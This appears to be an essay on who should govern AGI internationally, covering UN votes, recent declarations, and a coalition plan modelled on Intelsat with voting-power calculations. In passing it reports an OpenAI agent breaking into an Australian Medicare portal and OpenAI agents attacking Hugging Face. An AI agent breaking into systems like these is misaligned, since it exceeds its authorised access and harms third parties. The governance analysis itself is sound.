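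American diplomats also object to sharing authority with dictators. When the UN voted on its scientific panel in February 2026, the US delegate said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, AP (2026) reports. The concern is reasonable. Democracy Without Borders notes that the research institute V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in 2026, so autocracies could outvote democracies if each government had one vote.

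A vote in November 2026 suggests that governments do not always divide this way. A UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The United States, the European Union and Japan objected, as did Canada, Australia and New Zealand, though these last three said their objections were mainly procedural. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, but 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) adds that Brazil, India and Mexico also voted in favour.

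Counting people instead of states would probably have made the margin much wider. China, India, Brazil, Russia and Mexico have about 41 per cent of the world's people, while the opponents that EconoTimes identifies have about 13 per cent, even counting every EU member. An American could fairly object that nobody consulted the people of China or Russia.

Direct elections would solve this in countries where they are free. The parliament could leave a country's seats empty until the country held free direct elections, but then 1.4 billion Chinese people would have no say over a technology that could kill them too. It could instead let the Chinese government choose their representatives. Empty seats seem better for a parliament that makes binding laws, because the government's delegates would help to rule everyone else. An advisory assembly can admit them more safely, since it gives them little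 more than a chance to speak.

Statists also doubt that people who share no language or news media could form a single demos. India, the best counterexample, has 22 officially recognised languages, and about 640 million people voted in its 2024 election. But India also has a national government and a shared history of winning independence, and the world has neither. A world parliament might help create a public by giving people something to argue about together, as national parliaments did in some countries. About half of eligible voters took part in the 2024 European Parliament election, which gives modest grounds for hope, though many were probably judging their national governments.

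### Infeasible or not owed?

The United States would refuse to join. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf, and added, "You should do the same for your people." Kenya's parliament can regulate AI sold in Kenya, but it has no power over a training run in Texas. At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said that no single actor should dominate AI, according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

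American refusal makes a world parliament with power over AGI infeasible for now, but Americans may still owe outsiders one, just as a debtor who refuses to pay still owes the money. The philosopher David Estlund argues more generally that being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it, and that only inability can remove a duty.

The United States cannot currently remove some of the obstacles, even if it wants to. It could not hold a free election in China, and nobody yet knows how to check reliably what every large data centre is computing. Americans therefore could not reasonably owe the world a fully elected parliament by next year, but they could owe steps towards one, such as letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

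One can also accept that non-Americans have a claim to a say without accepting that Americans owe them a parliament. A treaty, or a veto for other governments over particular uses of AGI, might satisfy the claim at less risk. The case for a parliament depends on showing that these alternatives leave people without a voice of their own, as they do when their government is a dictatorship.

### What governments have agreed so far

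The UN's two bodies for AI can inform and discuss, but not decide. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) traces both to a General Assembly resolution of August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, chosen from over 2,600 candidates. They serve three-year terms and assess the evidence but do not make rules. The assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

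The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said it gave every country a seat at the table for the first time (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)). That is an improvement, given a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 UN members had no part in seven major initiatives on governing AI (cited in Mills's *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026)).

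A seat is of little use to a country that cannot afford to send anyone who understands the subject. Zambia gave this kind of reason for abstaining in November, saying nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. 王 and 陈 (2026) report in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* that New York will host it in May 2027. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible".

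Smaller groups of governments have gone a little further. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asks UN members to explore a new institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

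- Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, with the Commission's president.
- Elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). China's absence is notable because it does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The 20 countries that signed have about 6 per cent of the world's people, or just over 9 per cent if the Commission's signature counts for the whole EU. The Call does not bind anyone or define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

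The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 includes companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and the signatories:

- Governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign. China, India and Germany did not sign either, nor did Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI, which had all signed the White House accord in September. The nine governments represent about 340 million people, slightly fewer than live in the United States.

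The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The text also recognises that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm across borders, which could help people like the Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into. However, the "competent national authorities" meant to oversee safety standards for OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably be American. The French presidency's statement gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

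### Whom do the signatories speak for?

International law lets the governments of Norway and Bahrain sign international agreements for their countries, but only Norwegian voters have even an indirect say in what their government signs. They can vote out a prime minister whose position on AI they dislike. Bahrain's king, whom citizens cannot remove, appoints the government, and the country's courts have dissolved the main opposition groups.

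How much this matters depends on what a government signs. The Call asks for protection against dangers that would fall on Bahrainis as much as anyone, so their government can reasonably raise the concern without their authorisation, as a campaign group could. The government would need far better authority to accept a risk for them, for example by agreeing to a dangerous training run in return for early access to the model, and nobody should treat such a deal as the Bahraini people's consent.

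Elected governments can also have different priorities from other people in their countries. Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The respondents were not a representative sample, and a finance minister may have good reasons to want data centres. But a world parliament would at least give voters who cared more about safety a chance to elect someone who agreed with them.

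## What seats for allied governments give allied citizens

A coalition of only democracies ought to serve its citizens better than a mixed group like the signatories of the Paris Declaration, because all its citizens could vote their governments out. But how much it would do for a Dutch or Japanese voter also depends on the coalition's voting rules and on what she can find out about it.

### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

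Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, gives the most detailed design. He models the project on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. He expects many of his specifics to be wrong, and according to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it up.

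The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because they are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is at least as essential, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project and would vote according to their shares.

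| Shareholder | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
| All countries that keep to the rules on training | 10 |
| Later investors, who buy in stages | 23 |

Any country that bought shares and accepted the rules could become a non-founding member. It would get votes, profits in proportion to its investment, and the right to buy the most advanced chips. Companies and individuals could also invest but would have no votes.

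Each country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a representative on the board. MacAskill doesn't specify how the allies would divide their 15 per cent. If they divided it by economic output, the Netherlands would have about 1 per cent and New Zealand roughly 0.2 per cent, so New Zealand would have no seat despite being a founder.

The board would take most decisions by simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could take them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the AGI, what limits to put on its constitution, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights. Any four founders could block a major decision, and the United States could block one alone because the other members together have less than two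 thirds of the votes.

MacAskill's proposal also includes physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and unlocking the encrypted model would take two thirds of the founders. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. His fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own, but if the Dutch government destroyed its chips, the American ones would keep running.

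These arrangements would last only until members made a permanent agreement, which they would have to do within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the precedent. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the US share at 40 per cent and took management away from the American company that had been running the system.

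However, everyone negotiating in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. The draft treaty also has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the project had become a de facto world government by then, the United States would no longer need the allies who were asking it for concessions.

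### Votes and voting power

A member of a voting body can have a vote that never affects the result. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, gives the example of Luxembourg in the Council of what became the European Union from 1958 to 1972. Luxembourg had one vote, the other five members had two or four each, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. The other members' votes for a proposal always added up to an even number, so if they fell short of 12 they came to at most 10, and Luxembourg could only raise the total to 11.

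The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power. List every group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a group if the group would fail without it. If member *i* is critical in *η*ᵢ groups, its index is

*β*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ / (the total of *η* for all members).

Suppose member A has 52 votes and B, C and D have 16 each. If a proposal needs 51 votes, A can pass it alone, and the other three can't pass anything without A because together they have only 48. Every winning group needs A's votes and no one else's, so A has all the power.

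If a proposal needs 67 votes, A needs one partner. There are seven winning groups: A with one of the others (three ways), with two of them (three ways), or with all three. A is critical in all seven. B, C and D are each critical only as A's sole partner, since in any larger group A would still have another partner if one left. A therefore holds seven of the ten critical positions, and the others hold one each.

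| Votes needed | A's share of power (%) | Share of B, C and D each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100 | 0 |
| 67 | 70 | 10 |
| 75 | 40 | 20 |
| 85 | 25 | 25 |

The last row makes the small members' gain look larger than it is. The three members other than B can vote in eight different ways. B's vote changes the result in one of these when the threshold is 67, two when it is 75, and one when it is 85. Raising the threshold from 67 to 85 therefore weakens A without making B's vote any more likely to matter, though it changes what B can do. At 67, B can help A pass something that C and D oppose, while at 85 B can block something that everyone else wants.

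The share of votes needed to pass a decision can matter as much as how the votes are divided. In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Leech advises the United States to support simple majorities for all the Fund's decisions if it wants more influence there. In MacAskill's plan the United States already has a majority of the votes, so on ordinary decisions the allies are in the same position as B, C and D in the first row.

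The allies' power over major decisions depends on whether the two-thirds rule counts all shares or only those that carry votes, which MacAskill leaves open. Suppose only the founders have votes at first. If the rule counts all shares, including unsold ones, the founders have 67 per cent between them, which is barely enough, so almost any ally could block a decision by refusing. If it counts only shares that carry votes, the United States has 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent, and can pass a decision alone. Even if every country in the third row of the share table could vote, the United States would have 52 out of 77 once companies had bought all the remaining shares, still just over two thirds.

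The separate test of six founders out of nine would prevent this. The United States would need five of its eight allies whatever its share of the votes. It would be critical in 93 winning groups and each ally in 35, giving it about 25 per cent of the power and each ally about 9 per cent. But the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits this test, perhaps only for brevity. If governments signed that text and counted only voting shares, the allies could lose every vote on the board. An allied negotiator should probably care more about adding the test than about gaining another percentage point of shares.

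The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. But allied governments often vote together, and several of these governments depend on American troops. Most decisions at Intelsat were unanimous. The index describes what the rules make possible, which may differ a good deal from how governments would vote.

### From a voter in Utrecht to the board

Suppose a woman in Utrecht wants the project to deploy new models more slowly. Her influence has to pass from her vote through parliament, the government, its delegate, and the board to the people running the project.

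A Dutch voter's ballot also has to express her views on housing, tax and hospitals, so parliament can learn little from it about her views on AGI. In 2023, 15 parties won seats in the Dutch lower house. They took more than seven months to form a government, and its prime minister, Dick Schoof, had not stood in the election. A fast-moving project could deploy several models in that time. Japan's lower house can usually choose a prime minister much sooner, but the Liberal Democratic Party has governed for most of the time since 1955, so ministers there may have less reason to fear losing office.

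The government then appoints a delegate, and its choice affects how much control parliament has over that delegate. At the International Monetary Fund, each country's governor is usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, as Petróczy notes. The Dutch parliament can force out a finance minister who ignores it, but it can't easily remove a central banker, whose job is meant to be independent of politics.

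Even a delegate who does exactly what parliament wants can be outvoted, and the woman in Utrecht can't remove the American or Korean delegates who voted against him. The allies also couldn't count on winning later votes, as losers in a democracy usually can, because they could never win an ordinary decision without the United States.

The last link is between the board and the project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says its core idea is to give other countries influence over "only a relatively small number of decisions" and leave the rest to the United States. American managers and the company they hire would therefore know more than the board and might choose what to bring to it, in which case a delegate couldn't object to, for example, a test he hadn't been told about.

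The extra layer of government between allied citizens and the AGI is not the main problem. Suppose each founding country held a referendum on every major decision, and a decision needed the approval of the United States and five allies. Under the assumptions behind Lionel Penrose's square-root formula, a Dutch voter would have about a 1 in 34,000 chance of changing the outcome, compared with 1 in 54,000 for an American, because the Dutch electorate is much smaller. These referendums won't happen, but the figures suggest that the extra layer need not leave allied citizens with less influence than Americans.

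### Secrecy

Secrecy does more damage to accountability, because voters can only reward or punish a government for its delegate's actions if they know about them. An AGI project would have strong reasons to keep much of its work secret.

The Netherlands and Japan have both previously kept nuclear arrangements with the United States secret from their voters. For decades, Dutch governments would not confirm that American nuclear bombs were stored at Volkel air base, until a former prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, said so on television in 2013. Japanese governments denied that they had secretly let American ships carry nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. An official panel confirmed the understanding in 2010, about half a century after it began. Voters in both countries went to the polls many times in the meantime, but could not hold anyone responsible for a policy their governments did not acknowledge.

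Parliaments can examine some secrets on the public's behalf. The leaders of Dutch parliamentary parties are briefed on intelligence matters in a closed committee, but they may not repeat what they learn. In Japan, leaking a specially designated secret is punishable by up to ten years in prison. A closed committee can stop a minister from doing something outrageous, but its members can't share what they learned with voters deciding whether to re-elect him.

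Allied delegates might not get technical information about the AGI. Intelsat struggled to obtain technical information from military satellite programmes because of American export rules, according to Forethought. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so their delegates could have to vote after reading only a summary of test results that the British delegate had read in full.

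Some of this secrecy would be justified, since publishing a model's weights could put everyone in danger. But votes on which values the AGI should follow are much less sensitive. The board could publish how each government voted, and why, without helping anyone steal the model.

### The comparison with defence and trade

A defender of the coalition can reply that voters already accept long and partly secret chains of delegation. NATO's plans are mostly classified, and trade officials negotiate in private. The Netherlands has joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has around 1 per cent of the votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Moravcsik would add that it is fair to compare the coalition with democracies as they are, and American voters don't see the president's intelligence briefings either.

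This is a good answer to anyone who thinks delegation is undemocratic in itself, but a weaker defence of this particular plan. NATO decides by unanimity, so the other members can't outvote the Dutch government. Forethought finds that international bodies usually have their strictest voting rules where money, security or treaty changes are at stake. Dutch voters are therefore connected to NATO's decisions by a long chain of delegation, but their government has a veto. MacAskill's plan also has a long chain, and on most decisions allied governments would have no such power.

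Trade policy is also easier to reverse. Governments publish trade agreements before parliaments ratify them, and a country that regrets one can usually leave, whereas a decision to deploy a dangerous system may be irreversible. And if Dutch voters tolerate secrecy in NATO, that is evidence of sociological legitimacy, which doesn't settle whether they should have to tolerate secrecy over AGI.

### Information, consultation, votes and vetoes

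When governments offer allies "participation", they could mean any of four rights. A right to information lets an ally learn what the project is doing. A right to consultation requires the project to hear the ally before it decides. A vote counts towards the result, and a veto can stop a decision that everyone else supports.

A government can hold a stronger right, such as a vote or a veto, without holding weaker ones, such as the right to information. A delegate who votes without information is guessing, and a veto over secret activity is worthless unless the project has to report that activity. Britain's wartime veto over the atomic bomb gave British voters no influence, because they did not know the bomb existed.

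The table shows what MacAskill's plan would give one allied government, assuming that the founders' test is in the treaty.

| Decision | Strongest right | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build AGI | A vote on the developer and the safety policy; perhaps a veto through the kill switches | Approving each training run |
| Which values and rules it follows | A vote on limits to its constitution | Details within those limits |
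| Who gets access | A vote on deployment, on releasing weights and on excluding countries | Day-to-day access |
| How its holders use it against others | A vote on enforcing the treaty | Most military and intelligence uses by the United States |
| How they share its gains | A vote on amending the shares in the treaty | Any increase that the United States opposes |

An ally would have a vote of some kind in every row, far more than any foreign government has now. The vetoes are weaker than they look. No founder can block a major decision alone, though four together can, and MacAskill doesn't specify whether a single leader could use the kill switches. If one leader could, a panicking or badly informed government might shut down systems that hospitals depended on. If other leaders had to agree, the Netherlands would again have to find allies.

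The fourth row has the most serious gap. "When to deploy a model" might cover giving it to the Pentagon, but a US government that wanted to use AGI for a cyberattack would surely argue that doing so was an ordinary decision. Allies that care about this should get military use written into the list of major decisions.

### What each principle would require

Informing and consulting citizens is enough to satisfy the modest version of the all-affected principle. The project would publish its main proposals and answer objections from people in allied countries as well as from their governments. A confidential briefing for the Dutch foreign minister would not satisfy it, because Dutch citizens would still have no way to respond.

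If influence should be proportional to stakes, allied citizens should have many more votes. The eight allies have about 420 million people, more than the United States, but they hold 15 per cent of the shares while the United States holds 52 per cent. Each American would therefore have about four times as many votes as each allied citizen. That might be fair for choosing the site of a data centre in Texas, but not for deciding whether to take a risk of killing everyone.

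The narrow reading of the all-subjected principle requires a way to contest power. The founders' test gives the allies some protection as a group, but the United States and five others could still act against a single ally. Two additions to MacAskill's plan would help: a rule that the project may not act against a founder without that founder's consent, and an independent tribunal that could hear complaints.

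The wide reading also requires that citizens have a part in making the rules. Any rule that binds people in the Netherlands would have to go to a vote that the United States could not win alone. The Dutch parliament would also need control over how the Dutch delegate votes. Denmark has a similar practice in the European Union, where its ministers seek a mandate from a parliamentary committee before important negotiations. A Dutch committee with security clearance could give mandates for secret decisions, and the board could publish the votes a year or so later.

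A statist such as David Miller would probably be satisfied with much less. If the Dutch parliament ratified the treaty after a public debate and could later withdraw, the Dutch people would have used their own institutions to accept American leadership.

None of these views supports a board where the United States has a simple majority on everything, the votes are secret, and parliament learns the results from the minister. Allied governments would have seats, but their citizens would gain almost nothing and could be worse off in one respect. On Thomas Nagel's view, once the Netherlands had joined and paid for its shares, the woman in Utrecht would be partly responsible if the coalition attacked another country, even if her government had voted against the attack and was not allowed to tell her.

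## What an allied coalition owes to people outside it

If the Netherlands joined an American AGI project, the woman in Utrecht would at least have her government on the board, but a woman in Jakarta would not, though the project might affect her just as much. Supporters of a coalition say it would be more legitimate than an American project alone. This could mean that adding allies strengthens the project's right to make decisions only for the countries that join, or that it also strengthens the project's right to make decisions for Indonesia.

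The first claim is easier to defend. Dutch voters elected a parliament that can agree to share power over the Netherlands, but neither it nor the parliaments of Japan and Canada can agree to anything on behalf of Indonesians. If the right to rule comes from the participation of the people ruled, then unless Indonesia joins, a coalition of eight countries has no more right to decide for it than the United States has alone.

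Anyone who makes the second claim has to argue instead that allies would make the project treat Indonesians better. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill rates a coalition as more legitimate than a US government project but less legitimate than a UN-led one. He calls his list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control.

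### The case against a global vote

In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar give three main arguments for preferring a coalition of democracies to global democratic control:

1. Feasibility: the United States would have to give up a lot of power, so it would probably refuse. Pushing hard for a global vote might also make any shared project less likely, leaving the United States to build AGI alone and raising the risk of autocracy.
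2. Moral diversity: a good long-term future needs decision makers with different moral views, who can compromise with each other. Most of the gain comes from escaping one-person rule. Going from one ruler to 100 million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one.
3. Authoritarian opinion: in a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

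They hold these views weakly, and do not claim that a coalition is best all things considered.

The first argument is about what to campaign for, and it is probably right about Washington. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the US prefers coalitions it can help to shape. But an American refusal does not show that outsiders are owed nothing, and the same was true of a world parliament.

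The survey is weak evidence for the third argument. A Mexican who would like a strong leader in Mexico probably doesn't want an Indian or Chinese one to control AGI, so people with such views in different countries would find it hard to agree on a candidate.

MacAskill and Hadshar also point out that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, and that a global vote would not represent them either. But unlike future people, living people outside the coalition, such as Indonesians, can take part in a decision.

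### Counting the people left out

*Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the version of the note on the forum LessWrong, lists eight likely members: the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together they have about 760 million people, or 9 per cent of humanity, compared with 4 per cent for the United States alone. About 7.5 billion people would still be outside. About one in 19 people outside the United States would get a government on the board.

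The order-of-magnitude claim is correct as arithmetic. The world's 8.2 billion people are about 11 times the eight countries' 760 million, or just over one order of magnitude more. But the eight countries together have only 2.2 times the population of the United States, which is about a third of an order of magnitude. If including everyone else adds little, including the allies adds even less. MacAskill and Hadshar would then have to rely on their other reason for wanting allies, which is that several governments can stop one of them from turning the project into a dictatorship.

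The number of people represented is also a poor measure of moral diversity. All eight countries are rich. About a quarter of humanity is Muslim, but only 2 or 3 per cent of people in the eight countries are. A thousand people chosen at random from the world's population might well have more varied moral views than these 760 million.

Each excluded person has a claim to take part, which even a perfect measure of diversity would not answer. In 1992 about 3.3 million South Africans, all of them white, were entitled to vote in the referendum on ending apartheid. About 22 million people could vote in the 1994 election. On a logarithmic scale this is an increase of less than one order of magnitude, which understates the gain because it doesn't count how many more people had their claim met.

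MacAskill and Hadshar could accept this, because their second argument is about how well the long-term future goes. They could say that outsiders have claims, but that avoiding an autocracy matters more. This position is coherent, but a coalition that overrides people's claims for a good cause probably owes them something in return.

### Could a wider coalition be worse for outsiders?

MacAskill and Hadshar think other countries would find it harder to force a coalition to share its model than to force the United States alone, because a coalition would have more military power and fewer opponents, and could include the whole chip supply chain. This gives the woman in Jakarta a reason to worry. If the Netherlands stayed outside, it could refuse to sell its chipmaking machines until the project accepted limits on using AGI abroad. She might benefit from those limits even if the Dutch government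 was only protecting its own country. Once the Netherlands owned shares in the project, it would have less reason to demand them.

Outsiders also need other suppliers. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, because comparable American tools had more restrictions (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). MacAskill's plan would remove such alternatives at the frontier. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and any country that broke the training rules would lose all AI-related trade. He has a safety reason for this, since a monopoly would be freer to slow down.

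How much outsiders would lose depends on the gap between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) calls the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, an Indonesian company can use an open model and hardly notice being outside the coalition. If the gap is large and progress is fast, the world would divide into countries that have advanced AI and countries that don't. The gap seems manageable for now, since ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open models are already good enough for most business tasks. AGI could make the gap much larger.

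The best reply is that a coalition with more members has more checks. In a simple model by MacAskill and Hadshar, each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to succeed, the chance that all of them would try is 0.2^*n*, or 0.16 per cent for four leaders.

This assumes that the leaders' temptations are independent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a crisis that would tempt all four at once, while each leader's overall chance stays at 20 per cent. The risk is then about 5 per cent, which is roughly 30 times as high but still well below the 20 per cent risk with one leader. The number of leaders who must cooperate also depends on the voting rules. If the United States holds a majority of the votes on ordinary decisions, it may not need any other member's help.

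New members could also bring ties to excluded regions. Britain lets Commonwealth citizens who live there legally vote in general elections. If the Kenyan engineer in Seattle had moved to Manchester instead, she could help choose the government that appointed a coalition delegate. Japan trades and invests heavily in South-East Asia and might object to a decision that would impoverish Indonesia.

These checks protect outsiders best when members disagree. Members have strong reasons to stop any one of them from becoming a dictator, and doing so would protect Indonesians too. They have much less reason to stop the coalition from charging Indonesia too much or keeping most of the gains, because they would all profit.

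### Clubs, leagues and the nuclear bargain

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye used the term "club model" for the way rich countries had run much of the world economy since the 1940s. Ministers who dealt with the same subject negotiated in private and then presented the result to their parliaments. This made agreement easier, but it kept out the public and most poor countries.

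Members' checks on each other can fail to protect poorer countries, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) shows. Rich members cut each other's tariffs on most manufactured goods, but until 1995 they largely kept farm products and textiles, which poorer countries could sell competitively, outside the normal rules. India, a member from the start, could not prevent this. GATT's 23 original members grew to the 166 of today's World Trade Organization, but latecomers had to accept rules that others had written. China negotiated for 15 years before joining in 2001 on stricter terms than most existing members had.

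A league of democracies would have claimed authority over non-members. In 2006 John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed a "Concert of Democracies" that could approve the use of force when a veto blocked the Security Council. John McCain called for a similar league in his 2008 presidential campaign. Thomas Carothers, an expert on democracy promotion, replied that democracies do not share enough interests to act together on most global problems. He also doubted that such a league would suit a world already suspicious of American leadership.

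If a coalition of allies agrees to take a risk with AGI, their agreement is some evidence that the risk is justified, but they cannot consent to it for people outside the coalition. Similarly, second and third medical opinions are evidence that an operation is wise, but the patient still has to consent. If 60 democracies had approved an invasion of Sudan, their agreement would have been some evidence that the invasion was justified, but they could not have consented to it for the Sudanese.

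The Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to a fair exchange. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, but the others got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. About 190 countries have joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But the nuclear powers have mostly failed to disarm, and India never signed, partly because the treaty permanently divides countries into two classes.

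The countries that gave up the right to nuclear weapons agreed to do so, some of them under pressure, but MacAskill's plan would apply its limit on training even to countries that had not signed any agreement. A government that let a company train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's permission would lose its AI trade, which after AGI might be most of its trade. People outside the coalition, such as Nigerians, would then be living under its rules. On the factual version of the all-subjected principle, this gives them a claim to a say in those rules, which they might not otherwise have.

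### What governments outside the core ask for

Governments outside the likely core of a coalition ask for different things, some much easier to grant than others. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wants developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power (Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026)). A coalition could provide that without giving up any authority. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, asked for more when she told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" shaped by others (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026)). The prime minister of Belize warned at the UN of dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere".

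Governments made these claims, and Cambodians had no free election in which to endorse Hun Manet's claim. But Wagner's complaint would be fair no matter who made it.

China presents itself as the champion of such countries. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked the idea of "banding together into a petty us-versus-them clique" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). In July 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil, Russia, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The organisation may give outsiders another place to bargain, though a body based in China would have to pass the same tests as an American coalition.

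The United States already leads a looser group called Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains and does not build AGI. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan. Ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). The ten countries have about 26 per cent of the world's people, but only 8 per cent without India. Inviting India would add more people to a coalition than all of MacAskill and Hadshar's eight countries combined. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies, which suggests that Washington may choose partners for their money and location as much as for being democratic.

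Middle powers, the countries between the superpowers and the poorest states, could form their own group. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share research and computing power. The club could offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese AI, which would improve those countries' bargaining position. ECFR expects little interest in joint regulation at first, so the club would mainly seek capability. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also argues that middle powers cannot match either superpower alone but can preserve some choice by working together.

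Five of ECFR's seven proposed members have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, and Anews reports that an American official expected the European Commission to follow. The proposed members could still build their own club, since the declaration is about protecting supply chains. But the countries best able to give Indonesia an alternative are also the ones Washington most wants as partners.

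Middle powers base much of their case on their exposure to decisions made elsewhere. Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before the June order, which, as Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe, cut them off again. Indonesia could make the same complaint about a middle-power club that left it out. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a forum proposal, partly avoids this problem by suggesting that France, Britain, the EU or other willing states start a coalition that any country can join.

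### Terms that non-members could accept

A coalition that cannot include everyone could still offer non-members five things. Each helps to satisfy a different principle.

| Condition | What it helps to satisfy | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Open admission on published criteria | The all-subjected principle, for people whose countries join | People whose governments fail the test |
| Guarantees of sovereignty | Each people's right to self-determination | A say over risks that cross borders |
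| Shared benefits | Output legitimacy | Any influence |
| A hearing, with a duty to answer | The modest all-affected principle, and trusteeship | Power to stop a decision |
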